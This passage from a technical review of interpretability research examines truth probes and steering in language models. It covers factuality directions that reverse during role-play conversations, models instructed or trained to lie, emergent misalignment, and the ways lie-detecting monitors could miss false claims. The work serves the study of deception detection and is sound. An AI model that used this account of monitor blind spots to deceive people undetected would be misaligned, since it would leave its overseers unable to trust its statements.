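The Mahalanobis cosine weakens the geometric evidence for separate directions. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between the ordinary cosine and success at transfer, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the choice of measure. But Azizian and colleagues' probes also failed on tasks left out of training, and that result doesn't depend on how angles are measured.

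### Erasing some truth directions to find others

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, deleted every activation's component along the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. This gave five orthogonal general directions, all of which classified every domain well. The first had an accuracy between 85% (logical statements) and 100% (insider trading).

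Even the general truth direction isn't unique. Two probes can be at right angles and both detect truth well across tasks, which is another reason not to treat a cosine of zero as evidence of separate concepts.

The researchers then deleted these directions, along with others shared by smaller groups of domains, and trained a new probe on each domain. Each probe still worked on its own domain but was mostly near chance on the others. Each domain therefore contains information about truth that does not carry over to the others. A probe trained on a single domain can use both this information and the general kind, and how well it transfers depends on the mix.

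A second method, LEACE, erases everything that a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. After LEACE erased one type, probes trained on another were still nearly perfect on their own type, but they transferred to only some of the remaining types. If the model had only one general direction and one specific direction per type, erasing a type should have damaged transfer to all the others about equally. The uneven damage suggests that some directions are shared by only a few types. In a simplified mathematical model of these results, directions shared by three to six domains accounted for most of the structure.

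### Specific directions steered slightly better

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's behavior by steering Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

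These effects are small and would rarely change an answer. The ratio itself rose by about 5% with the specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. The test also favoured the specific directions, since it consisted of factual questions and many of those directions came from datasets of facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one.

The researchers suggest that a general direction may be only a combination of specific directions that is useful for probing, and that the model itself may use only the specific ones. In the three-domain example, for instance, adding (1, 1, 1) to an activation from the first domain would move it towards "true" along the first coordinate, but would also change two coordinates that are unrelated to truth in that domain.

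### Negation, difficulty and instructions

The truth direction can also change within a domain. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

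A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would fail in this way. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, where the same kind of probe handled both forms. A study would therefore have found a direction that depends on the wording if it looked only at an early layer, and a more general one if it looked only at a later layer.

Probes trained on simpler statements did poorly on harder ones, and using a later layer did not fix this. A probe trained on statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model can check two cities by comparing two facts, but the longer lists require counting. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

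The failure on three-operation sums is different, because even probes trained on those sums were poor at separating correct ones from incorrect ones. There was therefore little linear information about truth to transfer. Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline.

Poulis and colleagues then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. The ordinary cosine can mislead here too, but the old probes also lost much of their accuracy at some layers. Most of the change depended on the closing "Answer:", and without it the directions stayed close to the originals. The activation just before a model answers seems to encode its judgement differently from the activation at the end of a sentence it has only read.

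Asking the question also improved some transfers. Probes trained on sums with two operations had transferred poorly to simple facts, but they reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the question was included. Unrelated text of the same length changed the directions somewhat but did not improve transfer. So a developer can sometimes make a truth direction more general by changing what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations.

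### Longer conversations and irrelevant context

A closing phrase can have a similar effect in conversations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested probes on Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, using conversations written in advance. Probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly when small talk followed the lie.

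Every probe read the activation at the last token, which in the longer conversations came well after the lie. The researchers therefore ended every conversation with a fixed phrase that asked the model to consider whether it contained lies. With this phrase in both the training and the test data, probes trained on short conversations did much better on long ones. A control phrase that asked the model to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from giving every conversation the same ending.

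The researchers had subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, so a shift in the offset did not cause these failures. That subtraction also makes their method hard to deploy. A monitor processing a single conversation lacks the information to choose which average to subtract, so in practice it would also need a threshold for each format.

Irrelevant text before a statement can change a probe's score as well. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before each statement and measured how much it changed the score, using older models such as Llama 2. Only relevant premises should change the score. But for probes trained without premises, unrelated premises and random characters often changed it about as much as relevant premises did. Training with premises reduced the problem but did not remove it. More recent work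 has found that a factuality direction can reverse during a conversation.

### Domains that the probe has never seen

Developers usually want to know how well a probe will work on a domain that nobody thought to include in training. Testing a jointly trained probe does not show this, because the probe has already seen every test domain. A leave-one-out test, which trains the probe on all domains but one and tests it on that one, comes closer. Ying and colleagues did not report such a test. They advise training on data as diverse as possible, but warn that probes may still miss new kinds of deception.

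The leave-one-out results that others have published are mostly poor and depend heavily on the domain left out. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors of incorrect answers on two datasets and tested them on a third. Neither an ordinary linear probe nor the paper's more flexible version transferred reliably, and only the test on TriviaQA gave a clearly meaningful result. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), a more complex detector of reasoning errors had an AUROC from 0.59 to 0.91, depending on the dataset left out.

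Transfer is better between similar tasks. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) trained nonlinear probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question-answering datasets. These probes scored only 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on those datasets.

The number of training domains may matter too. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks, which may have been too few. But if the training set contains many datasets similar to the one left out, success on a leave-one-out test does not predict success on a truly new kind of input.

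A stricter threshold can make a probe accept fewer wrong answers on an unfamiliar task, but the probe then rejects more correct answers too. Azizian and colleagues tried to ensure that a probe would accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a task left out of training. With the usual threshold, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% on the worst fifth of tasks. They then used a version of conformal prediction designed for multiple tasks to set a stricter threshold from the training tasks. This cut the average to 9%, but also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

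## Factuality directions that reverse during a conversation

The truth probes in the previous section failed when the task or the format changed. In January 2026, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that a probe can also fail during a single conversation, even though the questions and their format stay the same. On questions about the conversation's topic, the direction reversed, and false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

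### Scoring both answers to every question

A language model wrote yes/no questions for the study, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. The researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the activation at the answer token to see how the model represented the correct and the incorrect answer in any context, whichever it would have chosen. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was correct, and kept 10% for testing.

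They summarized the results with a margin score. If φ is the probe's score before any threshold, then

margin = sum over questions of [φ(correct answer) − φ(incorrect answer)]

For example, suppose the correct and incorrect answers score 3 and −2 on one question, and 2 and −1 on another. The margin is 5 + 3 = 8. If the scores after a conversation are −3 and 1 on the first question and −1 and −2 on the second, the margin is −4 + 1 = −3. The margin is negative even though the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly.

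A change of offset, as in the earlier threshold example, moves both scores by the same amount, so it cannot make the margin negative. A negative margin therefore means that the order of the answers has changed on at least some questions, though the offset can change while the margin stays positive.

### Opposite day

The first test used a scripted three-turn exchange. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's replies then include the claim that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

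Before the exchange, a direction fitted without any context cleanly separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The separation shrank after the first turn and reversed over the next two turns. A direction for ethics, fitted on questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Both directions reversed in another model, Qwen3 14B, as well.

Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. It answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly without context, but only 11.8% on opposite day.

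The direction might have tracked only which answer was appropriate, so Lampinen and colleagues made the test stricter by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data. The new direction, which they used for the main experiments, had to score correct answers higher whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two longer conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

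In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Training on opposite day did not prevent the reversal. The table shows how often Gemma itself answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
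| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, accuracy fell on questions about the model's identity as well as on questions about chakras. This is understandable, since the model claims to be a god in that conversation.

The chakras result is the stronger of the two, because the other uses questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), whose correct answers are open to dispute. The stability of the generic questions is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in these same conversations, which favours layers where such questions are stable. However, the reversal did not depend on that choice. It appeared from the first layers that represented factuality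 reliably, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers.

Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a truth direction without using labels, also often scored below chance on the topic questions after a conversation, so the reversal did not depend on logistic regression. This method was less robust overall, since it often failed on generic questions too.

### Replays, arguments and stories

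A replayed conversation contains replies that Gemma might not have written. To check whether this mattered, the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The topic questions reversed in much the same way.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores switched back and forth as the model alternated between the two sides.

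A single exchange could also undo much of the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message asking the model to report any problems with its earlier replies, and a reply criticizing them. The margin for chakra questions rose from its low point most of the way to zero or further, but did not become clearly positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

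Stories had much weaker effects than role-play. When Gemma's side of the conversation contained a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the scores for related questions barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more, but still much less than role-play did. Reading or writing about an idea is therefore not enough to produce a full reversal. It seems to matter whether the model has been speaking as someone who holds the idea.

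The effect was also stronger in larger models. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4B version showed little change, possibly because it is worse at using a long context. These results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

### One steering vector with opposite effects

In a steering experiment in the appendix, Lampinen and colleagues used a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". Without context, adding this vector made the model answer "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding the same vector made it answer "No" more often to the chakra questions. In the consciousness conversation, the vector still made "Yes" answers more frequent.

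A developer who tested the vector in one long conversation could therefore have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use in others. This is the same failure that Tan and colleagues found with anti-steerable questions, except that here the question stays the same and the preceding conversation changes the sign of the vector's effect.

The vector may still have represented "this is true" while later layers had begun to turn that judgement into the opposite answer. Gemma got every chakra question wrong after the conversation, so in a sense its answers still depended on the facts, but in reverse. The experiment cannot test this explanation. It also cannot show whether the model uses the factuality direction from the main experiments, which the researchers measured at a different token, after the answer was in place.

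### Two readings of the reversal

On one reading, the conversation changed how the model represents truth. Correct answers about chakras moved to where incorrect ones had been, so truth has a different direction in that region of activation space.

On the other reading, the direction always tracked what the current speaker would assert, not what is true. The two usually match because the model usually speaks as a truthful assistant. When the conversation gave the model a different role, the speaker's view changed while the direction kept its meaning.

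Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role-play. If the scores reflected the model's knowledge of its own consciousness, that knowledge would have had to change with every message of the argument. It is more plausible that only the role changed. Role-play also fits the weak effect of stories and the similarity between replayed conversations and ones that Gemma helped to write.

On the second reading, the stricter direction could track what the character believes. Someone playing opposite day still believes the ordinary facts, whereas a character who preaches about chakras believes the claims, so the direction would stay stable in the first case and reverse in the second. It cannot just track the answer that the model would give, because the researchers had trained it to favour correct answers on opposite day, when the model mostly gave incorrect ones.

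The activations could still contain a global truth direction even if the calibration data did not isolate it. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a simple game. A model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could track either. In conversations with rivals, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the true value and the required answer must sum to 1.

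Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value when tested on rivals, an almost perfect reversal. A probe fitted on both groups had an AUROC of 1.000, so the activations still contained the true value. But the prompt stated the secret value, so the second probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt. It also had about twice as many training examples.

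Adding one kind of false answer to the calibration data does not guarantee that a probe will handle another kind. Lampinen and colleagues' stricter test also added contexts where truth and the required answer differ, but this did not stop the later reversals. When the model in Jayabahu's study had to work out the value from a comparison, a direction fitted on the original game fell to an AUROC of 0.282 in one case, although new probes fitted to that task reached 1.000.

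A better test of the two readings would be to fit a probe on many role-play conversations, some where the character is right and some where the character is wrong, and then apply it to a new character. If one direction worked for the new character, the reversals would be a calibration problem. If each conversation needed its own direction, the case that the representation itself moves would be much stronger.

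### A direction that turns from layer to layer

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) followed up these results by studying how such a change arises within the network. They gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements and instructed it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they computed a separate difference of means for each instruction.

In the earlier layers that separated true from false, the direction under the lying instruction was nearly parallel to the honest one. It began to turn away at about layer 9, and by the later layers it pointed almost the opposite way. The pattern held across a wide range of the 156 lying instructions. It also appeared when the model was told to agree with a user's false opinion, and in a task with no deception, where the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint.

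The model therefore seems to retrieve the fact first and then transform it to suit the instruction. Part of the late reversal may reflect the model preparing its answer, because the final layers prepare the next word and an instruction to lie swaps "True" and "False". That can't explain the reversal in Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments, where the answer was already in the text. They also found no early stage at which factuality was readable but not yet reversed, so a long role-play may work differently from an instruction to lie.

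Yang and colleagues came closer to identifying a mechanism. They took the average activations of selected attention heads from runs where the model lied and copied them into runs where it was honest. Copying just a handful of heads in the middle layers substantially changed the model's answers and rotated the factuality direction. Copying randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, but do not claim that one produces the other.

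The rotation also occurred when the model had a role with a motive to deceive, such as a salesperson on commission, but no instruction to lie. A salesperson can know that a claim is false, so in these later layers the direction appears to follow what the character says, even when the character would not believe it.

### Personas that barely changed the truth scores

A truth probe does not always reverse when a model adopts a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 personas from the past, including Charles Darwin. They compared falsehoods each persona would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether, with falsehoods on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

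When a system prompt described a persona, the model identified itself as that persona every time. But the truth probe still scored the persona's beliefs much like other falsehoods. For all 15 personas, it scored these beliefs only slightly higher than falsehoods the persona would have rejected.

The results more likely differ from Lampinen and colleagues' because of what the conversations contained than because these statements appeared in the user's message. Moving the statements to the model's own reply changed the results little. The prompts described who Darwin was without arguing for the aether, whereas in the chakras conversation the model had been promoting the ideas that the questions were about. Having the model defend the aether as Darwin for several turns before applying the probe would test this explanation.

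Training could change the truth scores more than prompting did. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In such a model, Sturgeon and colleagues found that the scores of false claims denying or excusing historical atrocities moved 28% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on a persona's answers moved the scores of the persona's false beliefs only 5% of the way. Role-play may therefore explain some changes in truth scores but not others.

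### Conversation as evidence about the speaker

If a conversation tells the model which role to play, its influence should grow as the evidence for that role accumulates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this with Bayes' rule. For a persona c, its alternative c′ and a context x,

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

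The first term on the right is how likely the persona was beforehand, and the second is the evidence from the context. In this account, steering changes the first term, and a conversation adds to the second.

Suppose the total starts at −4 and the conversation adds evidence in steps of 2. The probability of the persona then rises from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The two middle steps change the probability much more than the first and last, though each adds the same amount of evidence. A factuality score that follows the persona could therefore reverse within a couple of turns, even if the conversation changed gradually.

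The model of Bigelow and colleagues predicted Llama 3.1 8B's answers to yes/no questions about five personas with an average correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths left out of the fit. But it assumes that a steering vector shifts the total by the same amount in every context. Under that assumption, a vector could have little visible effect in some conversations, but its effect could never change sign. The effect of Lampinen and colleagues' vector did change sign after the chakras conversation. This suggests a limit to the theory but does not refute it, because the two studies steered different behaviours in different models.

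Other work has found gradual changes in concept directions. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without added context and found that both their angle and length changed, by amounts that depended on the layer. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Each direction was most similar to those of neighbouring turns. This is consistent with a slow drift, although neighbouring turns also share more content. As a remedy, the paper fitted one direction on all the turns together.

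Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Priors in Time* that the main interpretability methods neglect how representations change over a text. For example, researchers usually give each sparse autoencoder feature one label for the whole context. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a label that is accurate at the start of a conversation could be wrong by the end, although they did not test autoencoder features.

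### What a lie detector would miss

If the representation of truth moved, a lie detector fitted on short prompts would get true and false backwards on the topic of some long conversations, passing the false claims about chakras and flagging the corrections. The developer would need to recognize when a conversation had entered a region of activation space where the original direction is reversed, and use a different direction there.

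If the direction tracks what the character believes, the detector could catch a character who knowingly says something false, but would miss a false claim that the character believes. In the argument about consciousness, it would flag neither side. Sturgeon and colleagues also point out that a model that contradicts itself in two contexts may not be lying in either. The detector would be least useful in a conversation where the model sincerely encourages a user's delusion, because no one is lying.

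Routine checks could miss the problem under either interpretation. To check that a probe still works, a developer might insert general questions with known answers into long conversations. After the chakras conversation, the probe would have passed this check while ranking false answers about chakras above true ones. The test questions would need to be about the conversation's topic, which is harder to automate.

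Monitoring the role the model is playing, as well as the truth score, might help. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* reports that personas differ in activation space mainly in how closely they resemble the trained assistant. A monitor could treat truth scores as unreliable once the model had moved far from that role. Nobody has shown that this would catch the reversals, and it might miss conversations in which the model keeps its usual helpful manner while adopting a user's false belief.

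It is also unclear how common such reversals are in ordinary use. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a small number of concepts and a few conversations chosen as likely to change the model's answers. They also note that asking a question may change the role the model is playing, in which case the probe would measure a state that the question helped create.

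## Dividing activation space into thousands of regions

To use different concept directions in different parts of activation space, a developer first has to identify those parts. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Directions to Regions* with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from 1996 that divides data into regions and gives each region its own directions. They know of no earlier use of it on language models.

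### A centre and a few directions for each region

The model describes an activation x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the region's centre. The columns of Wₖ are a few directions along which activations in the region tend to vary, and z holds the distance to move along each. The noise is independent across neurons. The available directions depend on the region, unlike in a sparse autoencoder.

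Only the subspace spanned by the columns of Wₖ has a definite meaning, because rotating the columns among themselves gives an equally good fit.

Each region is a bell-shaped cloud, stretched along its own directions. Its covariance is Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ holds the noise variances. If πₖ is the share of all activations that come from region k, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x belongs there:

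P(k | x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / sum over all regions j of πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

N(x; μ, C) is the density at x of a bell-shaped cloud with centre μ and covariance C.

For example, suppose there are two equally common regions in a plane, with a noise variance of 1 in each coordinate. Region A has its centre at (0, 0) and the direction (3, 0), so its variances are 10 and 1. Region B has its centre at (6, 0) and the direction (0, 3), so its variances are 1 and 10. The point (4, 0) is closer to B's centre, but A stretches towards it and B does not. Leaving out a factor common to both, the densities are

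A: exp(−4²/(2 × 10)) = 0.449

B: exp(−2²/(2 × 1)) = 0.135

The probability that the point belongs to A is therefore 0.449/(0.449 + 0.135) = 77%. It would fall to 45% if B were four times as common as A. Within A, the model's best estimate of z is 1.2, which places the point at (3.6, 0) and treats the remaining 0.4 as noise.

### Regions for topics and for single words

Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 of these mixtures to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used two layers of each model, about a third and two thirds of the way through, and fitted three mixtures per layer, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. Each region had ten directions. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from text in The Pile, a large and varied collection.

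Some regions covered a broad topic, such as films, while others covered a single word or pattern, such as "National" in different contexts. Directions in broad regions more often separated meanings, while those in narrow regions more often separated grammatical forms. Increasing the number of regions made most of them narrow in Gemma, but most stayed broad in Llama even with 32,000 regions.

Broader concepts covered several regions. For instance, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a neighbourhood of emotions. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions shared its theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. On average, about 39% of neighbours shared the theme, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often randomly chosen regions share one.

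Annotators found the regions easy to label and rarely chose the "no pattern" option. But the BERT study showed that sentences with nearby activations tend to resemble each other, so almost any way of dividing the space into small regions would give them recognizable themes.

Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of a mixture's description of an activation was interpretable, measured by the length of its parts, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders, but the two figures come from different tests. Graduate students assessed the position within a region by judging whether an activation shared a concept with its neighbours. A language model assessed the autoencoders by comparing each active feature's published description with the text. The mixture's description also has only two parts, the centre and the offset from it, while an autoencoder's has many.

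### Locating facts that the model uses

To test whether the regions capture something the model uses, the researchers used a benchmark that requires changing the model's activations. In its RAVEL tests, a method has to identify the part of the activation that holds a fact about a city (its continent, country or language), so that changing only that part changes the model's answer as intended. The multiple-choice test requires the same for the position of the correct answer in a list.

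The table shows accuracy in per cent. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Masking and alignment search both use labelled examples. Masking selects neurons, and alignment search finds one linear subspace that holds the fact for every input.

| Model and target | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Masking | Alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
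| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

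The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder in all eight comparisons and masking in five. Alignment search won six of the eight, leading by 21 points on answer position in Llama. The comparison with autoencoders favours the mixture, because Shafran and colleagues fitted new, small mixtures of 25 to 250 regions to the benchmark's own training data. They then used labels to select the useful parts, as the benchmark does for autoencoders.

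On the RAVEL tests in Gemma, the centres alone did as well as the full mixture, so knowing an activation's region was enough. Answer position depended on the offsets within regions, and accuracy in Gemma fell from 80% to 39% without them.

Shafran and colleagues also replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer for the whole space. The single analyzer matched the mixture on RAVEL, so those results are no evidence that regions are necessary. It reached only about 35% on answer position in both models, and the researchers take this as evidence that harder tasks need local directions.

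The single analyzer probably just had too few directions to capture answer position. It had at most 50, while the mixture had at least 2,500 across its regions. Other methods show that answer position has a good global representation. Principal components, which are also global directions, scored 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama, above the mixture in Llama. Alignment search exceeded 91% in both models with one subspace for all inputs.

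### Moving an activation towards a centre

For steering, Shafran and colleagues mainly used the centres. They replaced x with

(1 − α)x + αμ

where α runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which puts the activation exactly at the centre.

This differs from adding a steering vector, because the step α(μ − x) depends on the starting point. Suppose the centre is at (4, 0) and α is 0.5. An activation at (0, 0) moves to (2, 0), while one at (10, 0) moves to (7, 0), in the opposite direction. The gap between them shrinks from 10 to 5, so steering also removes some of what distinguished the two inputs. Steps that point in different directions do not show that the concept's direction changes from place to place, since the concept could increase along (1, 0) everywhere in this example.

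For the next part of the network, the difference from adding a vector is smaller still. Llama and Gemma rescale an activation to a standard length before each component reads it, and

(1 − α)x + αμ = (1 − α)[x + (α/(1 − α))μ]

The next component therefore receives the same input as if the developer had added a fixed multiple of μ, which is 1 at α = 0.5. Only the length of the residual stream differs. Moving towards the centre shrinks the original activation, so the outputs of later layers have more influence on the sum.

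In a test on 100 regions in Gemma, adding a region's centre as a vector scored 0.124 on average, compared with 0.24 for moving towards the centre. Shafran and colleagues conclude that centres represent positions, not directions. But a centre also contains whatever all activations have in common. Subtracting the overall average from the centre before adding it would have made the comparison fairer, and the added vector would have been closer to a difference of means.

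The main experiment compared 250 centres or features per method at each layer. The researchers steered the models as they continued the words "I think that", and another model scored the results from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. The researchers combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. In Gemma, the centres' median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders and difference-of-means vectors. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, although the centres did worse at the earlier layer. Using more regions did not consistently improve the scores. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which trains a vector on labelled examples, beat the centres.

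The gain came from stronger expression of the concept, but fluency was somewhat lower. In Gemma, the centres scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for fluency, compared with about 1.00 for difference-of-means vectors. The methods also had different targets, since the researchers scored each centre on a description of its own region but built the difference-of-means vectors from descriptions of autoencoder features. A region for one common word may be an easier target than an abstract feature.

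Because every test started from the same three words, the experiment cannot show how steering varies between inputs. Shafran and colleagues also added individual directions from Wₖ. In a region about superheroes, one direction promoted "Superman" and another "Batman". These directions often promoted the same kind of narrow topic when the activation started outside the region. The examples are only illustrative, but they suggest that some directions found in one region keep their meaning elsewhere.

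### How much the boundaries depend on the method

A mixture with 8,000 regions will divide any data, even a single featureless cloud of points, into 8,000 pieces. Their size depends on the number requested, as the growing share of narrow regions in Gemma shows. Using ten directions per region was a compromise between detail and the amount of computation.

The layout of the regions also depends on where the centres start. Shafran and colleagues normally began with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around the nearest of a set of centres, and the final centres were 108 units apart on average. The average was 144 when they started from randomly chosen activations, and 72, with a worse fit, when they started from random numbers. These distances don't measure whether two runs would group the same texts together. Researchers would need to check that before treating a particular boundary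 as a property of the model.

The contrast between Gemma and Llama is better evidence that the regions partly reflect the model, because the same procedure, applied to the same texts, gave mostly word-based regions in one and topic-based regions in the other. The directions within regions also captured real structure. On new Wikipedia text, replacing each activation with the nearest K-means centre produced 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's error.

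Neither result shows that a concept's direction changes at the boundary between regions. Testing that would require fitting a separate direction for the same concept, such as truth, in each of many regions and comparing the directions. Each region would need enough labelled examples, which is difficult when there are thousands of regions.

This kind of map is least reliable for unfamiliar inputs. The mixture must assign every activation to some region, even if none fits, and Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the error can then be high however many regions there are. Developers could at least use a high error as a warning that an input lies outside the mapped space and that a probe or steering vector chosen by region may not apply.

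### Choosing a direction from the current activation

Other researchers avoid fixed boundaries and compute a new steering direction for each activation. There is some reason to expect this to improve steering. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the steps a nonlinear method produced for one behaviour fell into clusters with different directions, although the granularity scores of Robertson and colleagues implied that the direction changes only moderately on average.

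In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) train a function that scores how strongly an activation expresses a concept. They then steer along the function's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest from the current activation. If the score is linear, as in an ordinary probe, the gradient is the same everywhere and the method reduces to steering with a fixed vector.

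A nonlinear score can give a different steering direction at each point. For activations with two entries, (p, q), suppose the score is pq. Its gradient is (q, p), so steering along the gradient moves in the direction (1, 2) at (2, 1) and (−1, 2) at (2, −1). This raises the first entry at one point and lowers it at the other, which no fixed vector can do. Beaglehole and colleagues also used gradients of a nonlinear predictor, but they combined them into one vector for all inputs.

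Li and colleagues report stronger and more reliable control across several models and tasks. They designed the method for long texts, for controlling several attributes at once, and for cases where a fixed vector helps on average but backfires on some inputs. The method is likely to be weakest on inputs far from the training data, where nothing has constrained the learned score and its gradient could point anywhere. A fixed vector may also be wrong on those inputs, but it does not change unpredictably.

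Methods that take the direction from stored examples have a similar weakness, because they need relevant examples close to the current activation. *IDEEA* (2026) groups desired and undesired activations into clusters, pairs the clusters, and steers each token along a line between the centres of a pair. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) averages the directions towards desired examples and away from undesired ones, giving more weight to nearby examples.

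*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the direction and adapting only the strength. It calculates the strength as a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. The strength can be negative, so the method can in principle correct anti-steerable inputs. In the earlier example of regions A and B, reversing v in region B would change its cosine with the right direction from −0.41 to 0.41, but the step would still be 66 degrees off.

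### MetaSteer

Another drawback of using a separate vector for every concept is that a developer needs examples of each one. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues suspect that steering methods transfer poorly to new concepts because they apply a fixed change in a single step. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) train one intervention for many concepts and make its effect depend on the context.

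MetaSteer adds no vector to the residual stream. It changes the matrices that the attention mechanism uses to decide which earlier tokens matter and what to copy from them. Each matrix W becomes W + ABᵀ, where A and B are narrow matrices with few trainable numbers. Attention from token i to token j depends on the product qᵢ·kⱼ, where q and k are linear functions of the two tokens' activations. Changing both matrices gives

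(qᵢ + Δqᵢ)·(kⱼ + Δkⱼ) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·Δkⱼ + Δqᵢ·kⱼ + Δqᵢ·Δkⱼ

The last three terms depend on the activations of both tokens. The trained matrices stay the same, but their effect changes with the text.

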